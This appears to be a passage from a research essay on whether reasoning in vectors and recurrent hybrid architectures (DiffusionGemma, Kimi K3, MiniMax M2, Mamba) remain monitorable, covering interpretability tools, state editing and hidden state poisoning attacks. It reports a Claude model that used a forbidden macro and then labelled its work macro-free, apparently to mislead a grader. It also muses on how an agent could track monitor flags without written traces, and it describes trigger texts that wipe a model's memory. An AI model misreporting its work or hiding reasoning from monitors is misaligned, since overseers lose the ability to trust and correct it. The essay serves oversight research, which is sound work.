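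But in all these cases the researchers knew what to look for, and the models were small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies how the steps in such models causally affect each other, uses models with up to 4 billion parameters. One of the two methods it covers, CODI, trains the vectors to match those of a model that writes out its steps, which should make them easier to interpret than vectors learned without such a target.

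Natural language autoencoders can produce descriptions without a list of expected answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the basic difficulty, which is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can check a description directly. Anthropic therefore trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of what was there. The measure of success is:

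variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three Claude models. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, so their descriptions leave out roughly a fifth to two fifths of the variation.

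These descriptions have still been useful in practice. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model assumed the user spoke Russian. This led Anthropic to training data that paired translated English questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden, then labelled its work as free of macros. Its written output didn't explain why, but the descriptions mentioned misleading a grader.

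The failures matter just as much for a monitor. Descriptions often contain false details, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the text, and this didn't improve with training. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to control a model by editing a description. They changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edited text back into an activation and added the difference to the model. This worked only about half the time.

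Using such a tool on everything a model thinks would also take a lot of computation. The describing model is as large as the original and writes several paragraphs about each activation, so checking a thousand vectors could take far more computation than producing them. The three Claude models reason in text, and an autoencoder might do better or worse on vectors that have to carry a whole line of reasoning.

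### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, allows a test on a larger model that people use. It is a text diffusion model, adapted from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and predicts all of them at once instead of writing from left to right. It keeps the high-confidence predictions, replaces the others with new random tokens, and repeats this up to 48 times. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so a canvas takes far fewer runs through the network than generating 256 tokens one at a time would. The finished canvas then becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

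The current tokens aren't all that passes from round to round. For each position, the model also keeps a vector that mixes all the tokens it is considering:

vector = p₁ × (vector of token 1) + p₂ × (vector of token 2) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives each token. If it gives "retry" a probability of 60 percent and "timeout" 40 percent, the mixture contains both, but the canvas shows only one. These mixtures are called soft tokens, and some researchers also feed them to ordinary language models.

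*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, by Google DeepMind's own researchers, calculates a depth of at most 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between rounds. That is 28.6 times the original Gemma 4 model's depth of 21,235, less than the rough factor of 48 from counting rounds. The typical depth is about a third of the maximum because the model usually stops early.

To find out whether the mixtures hide anything important, the researchers kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3 percent. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens also worked, so the model didn't need anything else in the vectors for these tasks.

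The researchers then looked at the surviving tokens in answers to 800 real user prompts. With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent were recognisable guesses at the final text, even in the earliest rounds. But the definition of a guess was so broad that more than a thousand different tokens could qualify at a single position. A token counted if it matched the final token at its own position or at any of the ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 nearest in meaning to one of those final tokens. The top-eight version left many unexplained tokens in the late rounds. They were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

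Reading the tokens also doesn't always explain how the model used them. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning, DiffusionGemma initially leaned towards a two-digit number, then 9, and corrected this to 8 once it had filled in the reasoning. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The model needed the digit for the calculation, but the digit doesn't appear in the finished answer. The researchers found these cases by hand, and they list describing such processes automatically as an open problem. They also had trouble getting the logit lens to work on the layers inside each round.

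On OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as the original Gemma 4 model, despite writing shorter chains of thought. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about reasoning within a canvas, where the mixtures and revisions occur. The answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes everything from one canvas to the next through finished text, as an ordinary model does. In the one test of actual cheating, DiffusionGemma never cheated, so the test could not show whether a monitor would catch cheating.

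Redwood Research knows about these results but still counts the vectors as unreadable, as it does other mixtures of tokens. It expects tools for reading vectors won't fully replace written reasoning and will work less well as models grow. It would count a diffusion model as readable if the model passed only tokens between rounds, although it suspects the drafts would be harder to follow than normal reasoning.

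The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind examined one trained model, and its researchers say that much more reinforcement learning or a different architecture could make the vectors opaque. Redwood wants a rule that a company can apply before training a model. Redwood's caution seems right to me for choosing an architecture, because the evidence that DiffusionGemma is readable came only after Google had built it.

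### Could a compact thought be easier to read?

There is a serious argument that reasoning in vectors could make models easier to monitor. If a model needs six vectors where it would have written hundreds of words, an overseer has less to inspect. Each vector might correspond to one step, whereas the important steps in a long chain of thought are hard to find among the filler. Written reasoning can also mislead, as the forbidden macro shows.

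The small models support the first part of this, because their intermediate results sat in particular vectors where researchers could find them. But abstract chain of thought is just as compact and nobody can read it, so compactness alone doesn't make reasoning readable.

The point about misleading text is weaker than it looks, because the activations that exposed the macro came from a model that reasons in words. Overseers of a standard transformer can already compare its activations with its chain of thought. If the model stops reasoning in text, they have only the activations, which are less reliable, and no text to check them against. A full-bandwidth transformer still writes some text, but that text may cover less of its reasoning.

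The vectors may also be readable because the models were trained using written reasoning steps. Coconut's vectors replaced written steps one by one during training, and CODI's were trained to match those of a model that wrote out its steps. Hao and colleagues hope that future models will learn to reason in vectors during pretraining, without written solutions. That kind of training would do much less to encourage a model to keep one recognisable step in each vector.

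## Hybrid models with a fixed-size recurrent state

Most models that reason in vectors are research projects, but some of the largest open models already use recurrent layers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 24 of K3's 93 layers use attention with a growing KV cache, and the other 69 have a fixed-size recurrent state. K3 still reasons in words, so this is a much smaller change than Coconut's, but recurrent layers add some unreadable depth. Two companies have explained in detail why they adopted or dropped them.

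### How the state changes with each token

What a recurrent layer remembers depends on the rule by which it updates its state.

Mamba, a design from 2023, splits the state into channels. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, give the rule for one channel, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ Bₜ, where aₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

Here h is the state, x is the incoming number, B determines where in the state x goes, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The model learns A in training and calculates Δ and B for each token. The value of a sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and it lies between 0 and 1 because A is negative. The layer reads the state by multiplying it by another vector, which it calculates from the current token.

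Δ controls both how much of the old state is forgotten and how strongly new content is written. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state and adds the new content scaled by 0.1, while a Δ of 3 keeps about 5 percent and adds the new content scaled by 3. Mamba adds new content without first comparing it with what the state already holds on the subject. Suppose the agent debugging the web shop first suspects the payment function and later rules it out. A Mamba layer can let old content fade and add the new finding, but its update rule has no step for removing only the old finding.

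The gated delta rule, which the Gated DeltaNet design uses, has such a step. Its state S is a table of numbers, for example 128 by 128, that stores values under keys. Multiplying the table by a key returns the value stored there. For each token, the layer calculates a key k, a new value v, and two numbers between 0 and 1, called α and β:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer first multiplies the whole table by α. It then looks up the key in the reduced table, compares the result with the new value, and corrects the table by a fraction β of the difference. Suppose one number in the stored value is 4, the corresponding new number is 10, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The 4 shrinks to 3.6, which is 6.4 short of 10, so the layer adds 3.2 and the table now returns 6.8. If β were 1, the table would return 10 and nothing would remain of the old value. Values under unrelated keys only shrink by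 a tenth.

Small differences in α compound over a long text. If α stays at 0.999, about 90 percent of an untouched value survives 100 tokens, but at 0.9 less than 0.003 percent does. Gated DeltaNet applies one α to the whole table. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate α for each dimension of the key, so a layer can retain some kinds of content for a long time and quickly clear others. The two rules are identical if all the α values are equal, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

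### How much memory a hybrid saves

Consider a standard transformer with 64 layers and eight key-value heads per layer (a head is a separate set of keys and values). Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token, at 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

64 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 256 KiB per token

For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 32 GiB. Now suppose the company makes 48 of the layers recurrent, each with 32 states of 128 by 128 numbers:

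48 layers × 32 states × 128 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 48 MiB

| Length of text | Standard transformer | Hybrid's 16 attention layers | Hybrid's 48 recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 64 MiB | 16 MiB | 48 MiB |
| 131,072 tokens | 32 GiB | 8 GiB | 48 MiB |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 256 GiB | 64 GiB | 48 MiB |

The two designs need the same amount of memory at 256 tokens. Beyond that the hybrid needs less, approaching a quarter of what the other design needs as the number of tokens grows. But the hybrid's 16 attention layers still store data for every token, so only the recurrent part of its memory has a fixed size.

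Kimi K3 has similar proportions. Its cache grows by 27 KB per token, according to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used attention. For a million tokens, that is about 27 GB instead of 105 GB. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a recurrent state of about 54 MB per request on each of eight chips.

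An updated model, K3.1 Pro, followed in November 2026. Raschka reports that it keeps the 69 recurrent layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24. In these layers, a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, so the model no longer has to compare every token with the whole text. The model still has to store all the earlier tokens, because the selector can pick different ones at the next step.

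### What a fixed-size state can't recall

Hybrids keep some attention layers because a recurrent state is bad at recalling exact details from a long text. In the gated delta rule, two keys affect each other's values unless they are perpendicular, and at most 128 keys of length 128 can all be perpendicular to each other. Once a table holds more than 128 keys, writing under one key also changes what the table returns for others. A model has many such tables and can tolerate a little interference, so its recall gets worse gradually.

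Koren and colleagues study this with a test called associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, and when it later sees B it has to answer 3. For a simplified Mamba layer, they prove that reliable recall requires a state whose size grows as follows:

numbers in the state ∝ number of facts × log(size of the vocabulary)

A layer that can handle at most 1,000 pairs would need a state twice as large to handle 2,000. Increasing the vocabulary from a thousand symbols to a million would also double the required state size. The accuracy of trained Mamba models fitted the theory well, although the researchers had to adjust a constant for the full design. A better update rule can use the state more fully but can't remove the limit, because remembering random facts takes a certain number of bits wherever a model stores them.

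Update rules differ a lot in practice. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Moonshot, introduced Kimi Delta Attention and compared it with other designs in tiny two-layer models. The models had to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall values for several keys, and keep track of 64 separate stacks as items were added and removed. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate on all three tasks at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, failed all three. Even so, the report calls retrieval from long texts the main weakness of models that have only recurrent layers.

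Poor recall could help overseers, because an agent that can't retain the details of a long plan in its state would have to write them down or reread them, and either would leave traces. But users want exact recall, for instance of a function name from 50,000 tokens ago, so companies add attention layers to provide it. The KV cache in those layers can also hold details that the model hasn't written down, so a hybrid gives overseers little of the protection they might expect from a fixed-size memory.

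### Kimi Linear's comparison with full attention

Several companies have chosen a similar mix. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as having only a few full attention layers among its recurrent ones. AI21's Jamba alternates Mamba layers with attention, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes, and so does IBM's Granite 4. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's recurrent layer.

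In an unusually careful published comparison of hybrid and ordinary models, Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token. One used full attention throughout, in a variant that compresses the cache. The other two were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet layers and one, called Kimi Linear, with Kimi Delta Attention layers.

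| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding details in a long text) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling apart similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Frames (questions that combine sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
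| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did better than the full-attention model on most tests, so at this size switching did not reduce quality overall. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did slightly worse than full attention on long texts, which suggests that the result depends on the details of the update rule. Both hybrids also did worse than full attention on Frames, which requires combining facts from several documents. Moonshot designed Kimi Linear and ran the tests itself, but it released the weights.

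The researchers varied the ratio of recurrent to attention layers in smaller, 16-layer models and measured perplexity on high-quality text that differed from the training data. Three recurrent layers per attention layer gave a perplexity of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for full attention. One recurrent layer per attention layer did almost as well, at 5.66, but would have needed more computing resources to run. With 15 recurrent layers per attention layer, perplexity rose to 5.82.

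The savings grow with the length of the text. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid took about as long as full attention to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. With a million tokens in context, the hybrid could produce up to six times as many new tokens per second. Part of that gain comes from serving more users at once on the same chips, which the smaller cache makes possible.

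No such comparison exists for K3. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. But Moonshot also changed the experts, the connections between layers and the training data, so it is unclear how much the recurrent layers contributed.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax (2025), another Chinese company, published the opposite conclusion on 30 October 2025, the same day Moonshot submitted its report on Kimi Linear. MiniMax had built an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, as a hybrid, but returned to full attention in every layer of its successor, M2, and users kept asking why.

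The recurrent layers in MiniMax-Text-01 used Lightning Attention, which has a simpler update rule than Gated DeltaNet. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives it as:

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The factor γ is fixed for each head, so the state decays at the same rate whatever the input. The rule also adds new values without correcting old ones.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives several reasons for the reversal. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts. MiniMax developed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. However, Sun could not tell whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or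 whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had noticed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which the new layers were meant to save.

The software for recurrent layers was also immature. The layers needed higher numerical precision than attention did, and they didn't work well with prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work when many requests begin with the same text. It was unclear how to combine them with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

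*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports results for a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers attend only to recent tokens. It matched full attention on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on one test of tracking words through 32,000 tokens of text. At 128,000 tokens, its score on the same test fell from 90 to 72. It also fixed fewer bugs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks (50.2 percent, compared with 54.7 with full attention). These layers weren't recurrent, but the results support Sun's point that common benchmarks can miss a serious loss.

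The two companies' findings don't necessarily conflict. Moonshot's update rule is more selective than MiniMax's, and Moonshot tested it on a much smaller model than M2, which has 230 billion parameters. MiniMax's problems became obvious only at scale. K3 is more than ten times M2's size and does very well for an open model, so recurrent layers evidently don't rule out strong performance. But a transformer trained in the same way might still be better at multi-hop reasoning.

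Engineers have since solved much of the software problem. A server can safely share a KV cache between requests because its old entries never change, but recurrent layers overwrite their state at every token, and the update can't be reversed to recover an earlier state. LMSYS, which helped adapt the SGLang software to K3, therefore saves copies of the state at intervals. To return to an earlier point in the text, the server loads the last copy saved before that point and reprocesses the tokens in between. For speculative decoding, the server stores the inputs to each update, which take about 1 KB instead of the 64 KB of a full state, and applies only those for accepted tokens.

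An early version of that second technique used a slightly different formula, which made the state drift from its correct value while every output still looked right. Watching the model's text wouldn't have been enough to find the error. Engineers did find it, and they now reproduce the state exactly.

### Combining a million updates in 20 rounds

Since a recurrent layer updates its state at every token, one might expect its opaque serial depth (the longest unreadable chain of computation) to grow by a step or more per token. That is true of classic recurrent networks. A typical update there is:

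hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

The function tanh squeezes each number into the range between −1 and 1. Because of this, there is no general shortcut for computing the state after a thousand tokens, so the network has to process them in order.

Mamba and Gated DeltaNet leave out the squeezing. For a single number in a Mamba state, with b standing for whatever the layer adds, two updates in a row are:

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

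Two successive updates combine into one of the same form, with a₂a₁ as the factor and a₂b₁ + b₂ as the addition. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as it can when summing a long list of numbers. A text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 20 rounds. This works because a layer calculates a and b from its input at each token, without using its own state, so they are all available before the combining starts.

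The gated delta rule does consult the state when it looks up the old value, but it only ever multiplies the state and adds to it. With I as the table that leaves everything unchanged, one can rewrite the rule as:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ × αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

This is again a factor and an addition, but the factor is now a 128-by-128 table of numbers. Multiplying two such tables takes about eight steps, one for the products and seven to add up 128 of them in pairs. Over 20 rounds that comes to roughly 160 steps, compared with about 20 for an attention layer to sum over the same text. In the earlier example of a 64-layer transformer with a depth of 5,696, making 48 of the layers recurrent would add about 6,700 steps. The model would be a little over twice as deep, but a classic recurrent network's longest unreadable chain would be far longer, at millions of steps.

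Redwood Research uses this pairwise calculation even for models that process tokens one at a time in practice, because Redwood measures depth by the shortest computation that gives the same result. A recurrent layer also can't send a result to a lower layer, so the main argument for monitoring written reasoning still applies to hybrids.

The added depth can still help a model. In Moonshot's test with 64 stacks, the model had to track a long series of changes without writing down intermediate results. According to the theoretical work described earlier, depth that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size is enough for this kind of tracking. An agent could perhaps also track which files it had changed, or which of its actions a monitor had flagged, without writing anything down. Developing a new plan this way would be much harder, because the agent would have to use each conclusion to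 decide what to work out next.

Redwood found that K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls it the one very recent exception to the slow growth in depth among open models since GPT-4. It considers the change "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, though probably less so than if Moonshot had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. Redwood discounts the extra steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro because they only rescale 16 numbers at a time, but it doesn't discount those in K3, because K3's recurrent layers are a learned part of the model and carry information about the whole text.

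Redwood based this judgement on K3's architecture, not on tests of how well monitors can follow its reasoning. Moonshot, which publishes its models under the name Kimi, warns in its announcement of K3 that output quality "may become highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it (Kimi, 2026). This hints that K3 still depends on its written reasoning, but it may simply be that the model performs badly with a format it didn't see in training.

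### What moved the two companies

Neither Kimi's announcement nor Sun's explanation mentions monitoring. Moonshot wanted to make long texts affordable to process, especially for agents and for reinforcement learning, where models produce very long outputs. Kimi credits its recurrent layers, together with prefix caching, for K3's competitive price. Users pay $3 per million input tokens, or 30 cents if the server has already processed the same text, as happens more than 90 percent of the time in programming work. Raschka sees the same push for efficiency in Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek V4.

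Sun calls the race for efficient attention "a race to save compute" and thinks hardly anyone would bother with it if computing power were unlimited. But MiniMax wouldn't accept a worse model in return for lower costs, so it went back to full attention. As a result, M2 has less opaque depth than a recurrent hybrid of the same size would have. This helps overseers, although oversight played no part in MiniMax's decision.

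They can't count on this happening again. Sun expected the case for attention that uses less compute to get stronger as texts got longer, and in May 2026 VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that MiniMax's next model would give up full attention to run faster.

How much a company would lose by avoiding recurrent layers would depend mostly on how long its users' texts are. On ordinary conversations, judging by Moonshot's figures, it would lose almost no speed and perhaps a few points on some tests. An agent working with a million tokens of context would need about four times as much cache as a hybrid and might produce new tokens at a sixth of the rate. The losses would be largest for agents, where monitoring matters most and overseers most want to keep models shallow.

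Sparse attention could reduce that penalty. It avoids most of the computation on long texts without adding a recurrent state, and Redwood notes that its depth grows more slowly on very long texts than full attention's does. The model still has to store its whole cache, so it saves less memory than a hybrid. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3, and K3.1 Pro combines it with recurrent layers, so at least two companies already consider it good enough for their main models.

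## Reading, editing and corrupting a recurrent state

A recurrent state might still make oversight easier because it is so small. In the earlier example of a 64-layer hybrid, the state contains about 25 million numbers, while a standard transformer's cache for a million tokens would be over 5,000 times as large. An overseer could in principle examine the whole state after every step, fix whatever was wrong and let the agent continue. This would require tools that show what the numbers mean and can change one item without disturbing the rest. It would also be safe only if attackers couldn't make such changes.

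### Recovering stored facts

Koren and colleagues calculated how large a Mamba state has to be for reliable recall and worked out how the model stores the pairs in their test, such as B 3. A short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those just before it, lets the model treat B and 3 as a pair. The layer adds this pair to its state, using a compressed version of B's vector as the key. When B appears again, the layer multiplies the state by the same compressed vector. This returns B's pair nearly intact and only faint traces of the others, because the compressed vectors of different tokens are almost perpendicular.

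Printed out, the state is a grid of numbers with no visible pattern. But the model's own weights can convert it into a table of words:

table = (weights that turn stored vectors into words) × state × (weights that turn words into queries)

The table has a column for every possible key and a row for every possible value, and the cells for pairs from the text stand out. With 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, about 16 of roughly a million cells should stand out.

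This is close to what an overseer would want, since it shows the contents of the state without anyone having to guess what to look for. But the method is for a single-layer version of Mamba without its gates and other non-linear parts, and the facts are random pairs of symbols. A finding an agent makes while working, such as that the retry code sends a request twice, isn't just one token stored under another. In a large model it would probably also be spread over many layers, whose vectors don't have to correspond to single words.

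### Tracing influence and comparing concepts

Other tools work on ordinary language models but reveal less. In a transformer, attention weights give a first impression of which earlier tokens the model is using. Mamba has no such weights, but researchers can calculate an equivalent map for each channel of its state. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, so a single text would produce about 49,000 maps. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) combines these maps into one score for each pair of tokens.

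Pitorro and Treviso tested the scores on a copying task, where each copied token should depend on its original. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the true sources first. In Mamba-2 it was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for an earlier method, but in the original Mamba it was only 0.47, compared with 0.36. The scores are approximate because Mamba contains a non-linear function whose output doesn't divide exactly among the input tokens. Removing that function makes the scores exact, and they report that the model then does its tasks equally well, but a company would have to retrain the model.

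*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) estimates how strongly each token can affect everything that comes after it. In Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, recent tokens had the most influence, and influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers. These estimates could help an overseer decide where to look, but they can only show that a conclusion drew on line 900 of the source code, not what the model concluded.

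If Mamba forms the same concepts as a transformer, tools developed for transformers might work on it too. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using sparse autoencoders. These re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" out of thousands, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The researchers ran Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features to the Pythia feature active on the most similar set of tokens, and they call 99.98 percent of Mamba's features aligned.

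That figure means much less than it seems to. The researchers measured the similarity of two features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The best match in the study scored 0.41, so two features active on 100 tokens each would have shared about 58. The researchers set the cut-off for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, and they didn't check how random pairs would score. They also took the features from the vectors passed between layers, not from the recurrent state.

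One of their examples bears on the state's limited size. A Mamba feature was active on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades, while its closest match in Pythia was active only on the timestamps. Mamba may have to represent unrelated things with the same feature because it has less room, though one pair of features isn't enough evidence to establish that.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

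Researchers have had more success with small recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network with 1.29 million parameters and finds a plan in its hidden state. The plan predicts the network's moves, and changing the plan changes those moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept in a network's activations, to follow such a plan as it develops. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps of computation before its first move, the plan became more accurate with each step.

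*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies individual channels that represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. These results show that people can read and even change a plan in a recurrent state, and that a recurrent network can make and revise a plan without producing written reasoning.

Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because a plan consists of moves in four directions across a small board, so researchers know what to look for. An AI agent's plan could involve anything. Even in Sokoban, researchers in the 2024 study could see what the network was going to do but could not find where it represents how good each plan is. The Sokoban networks are also classic recurrent networks, which can do much longer chains of unwritten reasoning than Mamba can.

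### Edits to the weights and edits to the state

Early work on editing language models changed their weights. ROME and MEMIT find where a transformer's weights encode a fact and rewrite it there, and in 2024 Sharma and colleagues looked for where Mamba stores facts. These methods change the facts a model uses in every conversation, not the information it has stored during one task. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), Li tried ROME and a form of fine-tuning as ways to update a detail in a single request. The edits affected other users' requests, damaged unrelated decisions and took 30 to 50 times as long as editing the cache.

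In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed models' activations at run time without changing their weights. In Mamba-130M, they found that layer 20 of 24 forced a lot of information through a narrow part of the network. They multiplied 435 of that layer's 768 activation components by five and another 155 by two. With similar changes to other models, scores rose by an average of 8.27 percent across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks.

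This amplifies most of a layer at once, so an overseer couldn't use it to correct one mistaken belief. Steering the wrong part of the model can also lower performance. The unmodified model scored 72.5 percent on an instruction-following test. Steering a neighbouring layer instead reduced this to between 59 and 69 percent, and steering the wrong components within layer 20 reduced it to as little as 33.5 percent. Even the recommended steering only matched the unmodified model's score in this comparison, although the paper elsewhere reports its largest gain on the same benchmark.

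In another experiment, Mohan and colleagues disabled components linked to factual knowledge and measured how uncertain the models became about nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Mamba's average perplexity rose from 50 to 138, while a small transformer's hardly changed (99 before and 95 after). Facts in Mamba seem to depend on a few shared components, so interfering with those components affects many facts together, which may make precise edits difficult.

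An overseer can intervene more precisely while the model is still reading. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this in Gated DeltaNet layers to make models less sycophantic and less stubborn. It changes β, the number that determines how far each token corrects the state. It multiplies β by a number below 1 for text that merely pressures the model, and moves β closer to 1 for text that contains evidence. In the earlier example, the layer held 3.6 and the new text supplied the value 10, so a β of 0.5 moved the stored number to 6.8. Lowering β to 0.1 would give 4.24 instead, and raising it to 0.75 would give 8.4. The weights stay the same, but the altered state affects everything the model writes afterwards.

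This works only if someone knows in advance which passages to play down. Removing an item that is already in the state is harder. Suppose an overseer knew the key k under which a delta-rule layer had stored it, and that all keys have length 1. One extra update, with nothing forgotten elsewhere and an empty new value, would then erase the item:

new S = S − (S k)kᵀ

Looking up k would now return nothing, but looking up another key q would return its old value minus (k · q) times the deleted value. If the two keys are perpendicular, k · q is zero and the result for q doesn't change. Two random keys of 128 numbers typically overlap by about 0.09, so the edit would change what every other key returns by about 9 percent of the deleted value. The overseer would also have to find the right key in every layer that stored part of the finding.

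Better designs could make such edits cleaner. *Gated DeltaNet-2* uses separate controls for erasing old content and writing new content, whereas the original rule uses β for both. The change was meant to improve performance, and it helped most with recalling details from long texts. It might also let overseers clear an item without replacing it.

### How a short input can empty the state

An attacker can damage the state without having access to it, because every token the model reads changes it. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) show that a short piece of text, which they call a trigger, can make Mamba lose most of what it has read.

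The attack exploits Mamba's use of each token to set how much old content it keeps. This is normally useful, for instance when a text changes the subject. In the earlier example, a token with a Δ of 3 kept about 5 percent of the old state, so three such tokens in a row would keep about 0.01 percent. If every token in a trigger keeps at most a fraction ρ of the state, then L tokens keep at most ρ^L. The last token still writes new content at full strength, so with a long enough trigger the new content outweighs the old.

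To check this, Le Mercier and colleagues built six-token triggers by trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. With the most effective trigger, the first layer's state was almost the same whether or not the model had read a text before the trigger. The cosine similarity between the two states was 0.997, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

A transformer doesn't have this weakness, because its cache entries for earlier tokens stay in place and later layers can still look them up. In a hybrid, the attention layers might make up for what the recurrent layers have lost.

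### Losses in Mamba, Jamba and the transformers

The researchers built a test from 120 abstracts of machine learning papers. A model reads one abstract, then a trigger, then six unrelated abstracts, and then answers true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The researchers wrote seven triggers in ordinary language, such as passages that imitate a finished answer or tell the model to disregard what came before. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

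| Model | Design | No trigger | Average with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, seven-eighths Mamba blocks | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba lost over 60 percent of its score, but that score was low to begin with. Without a trigger, it answered only about 62 percent of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 50. Five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no clear effect. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, scored close to chance even without a trigger, so the researchers added SmolLM3 to show that a capable transformer isn't affected either. They had no equally capable, instruction-tuned Mamba model to compare it with.

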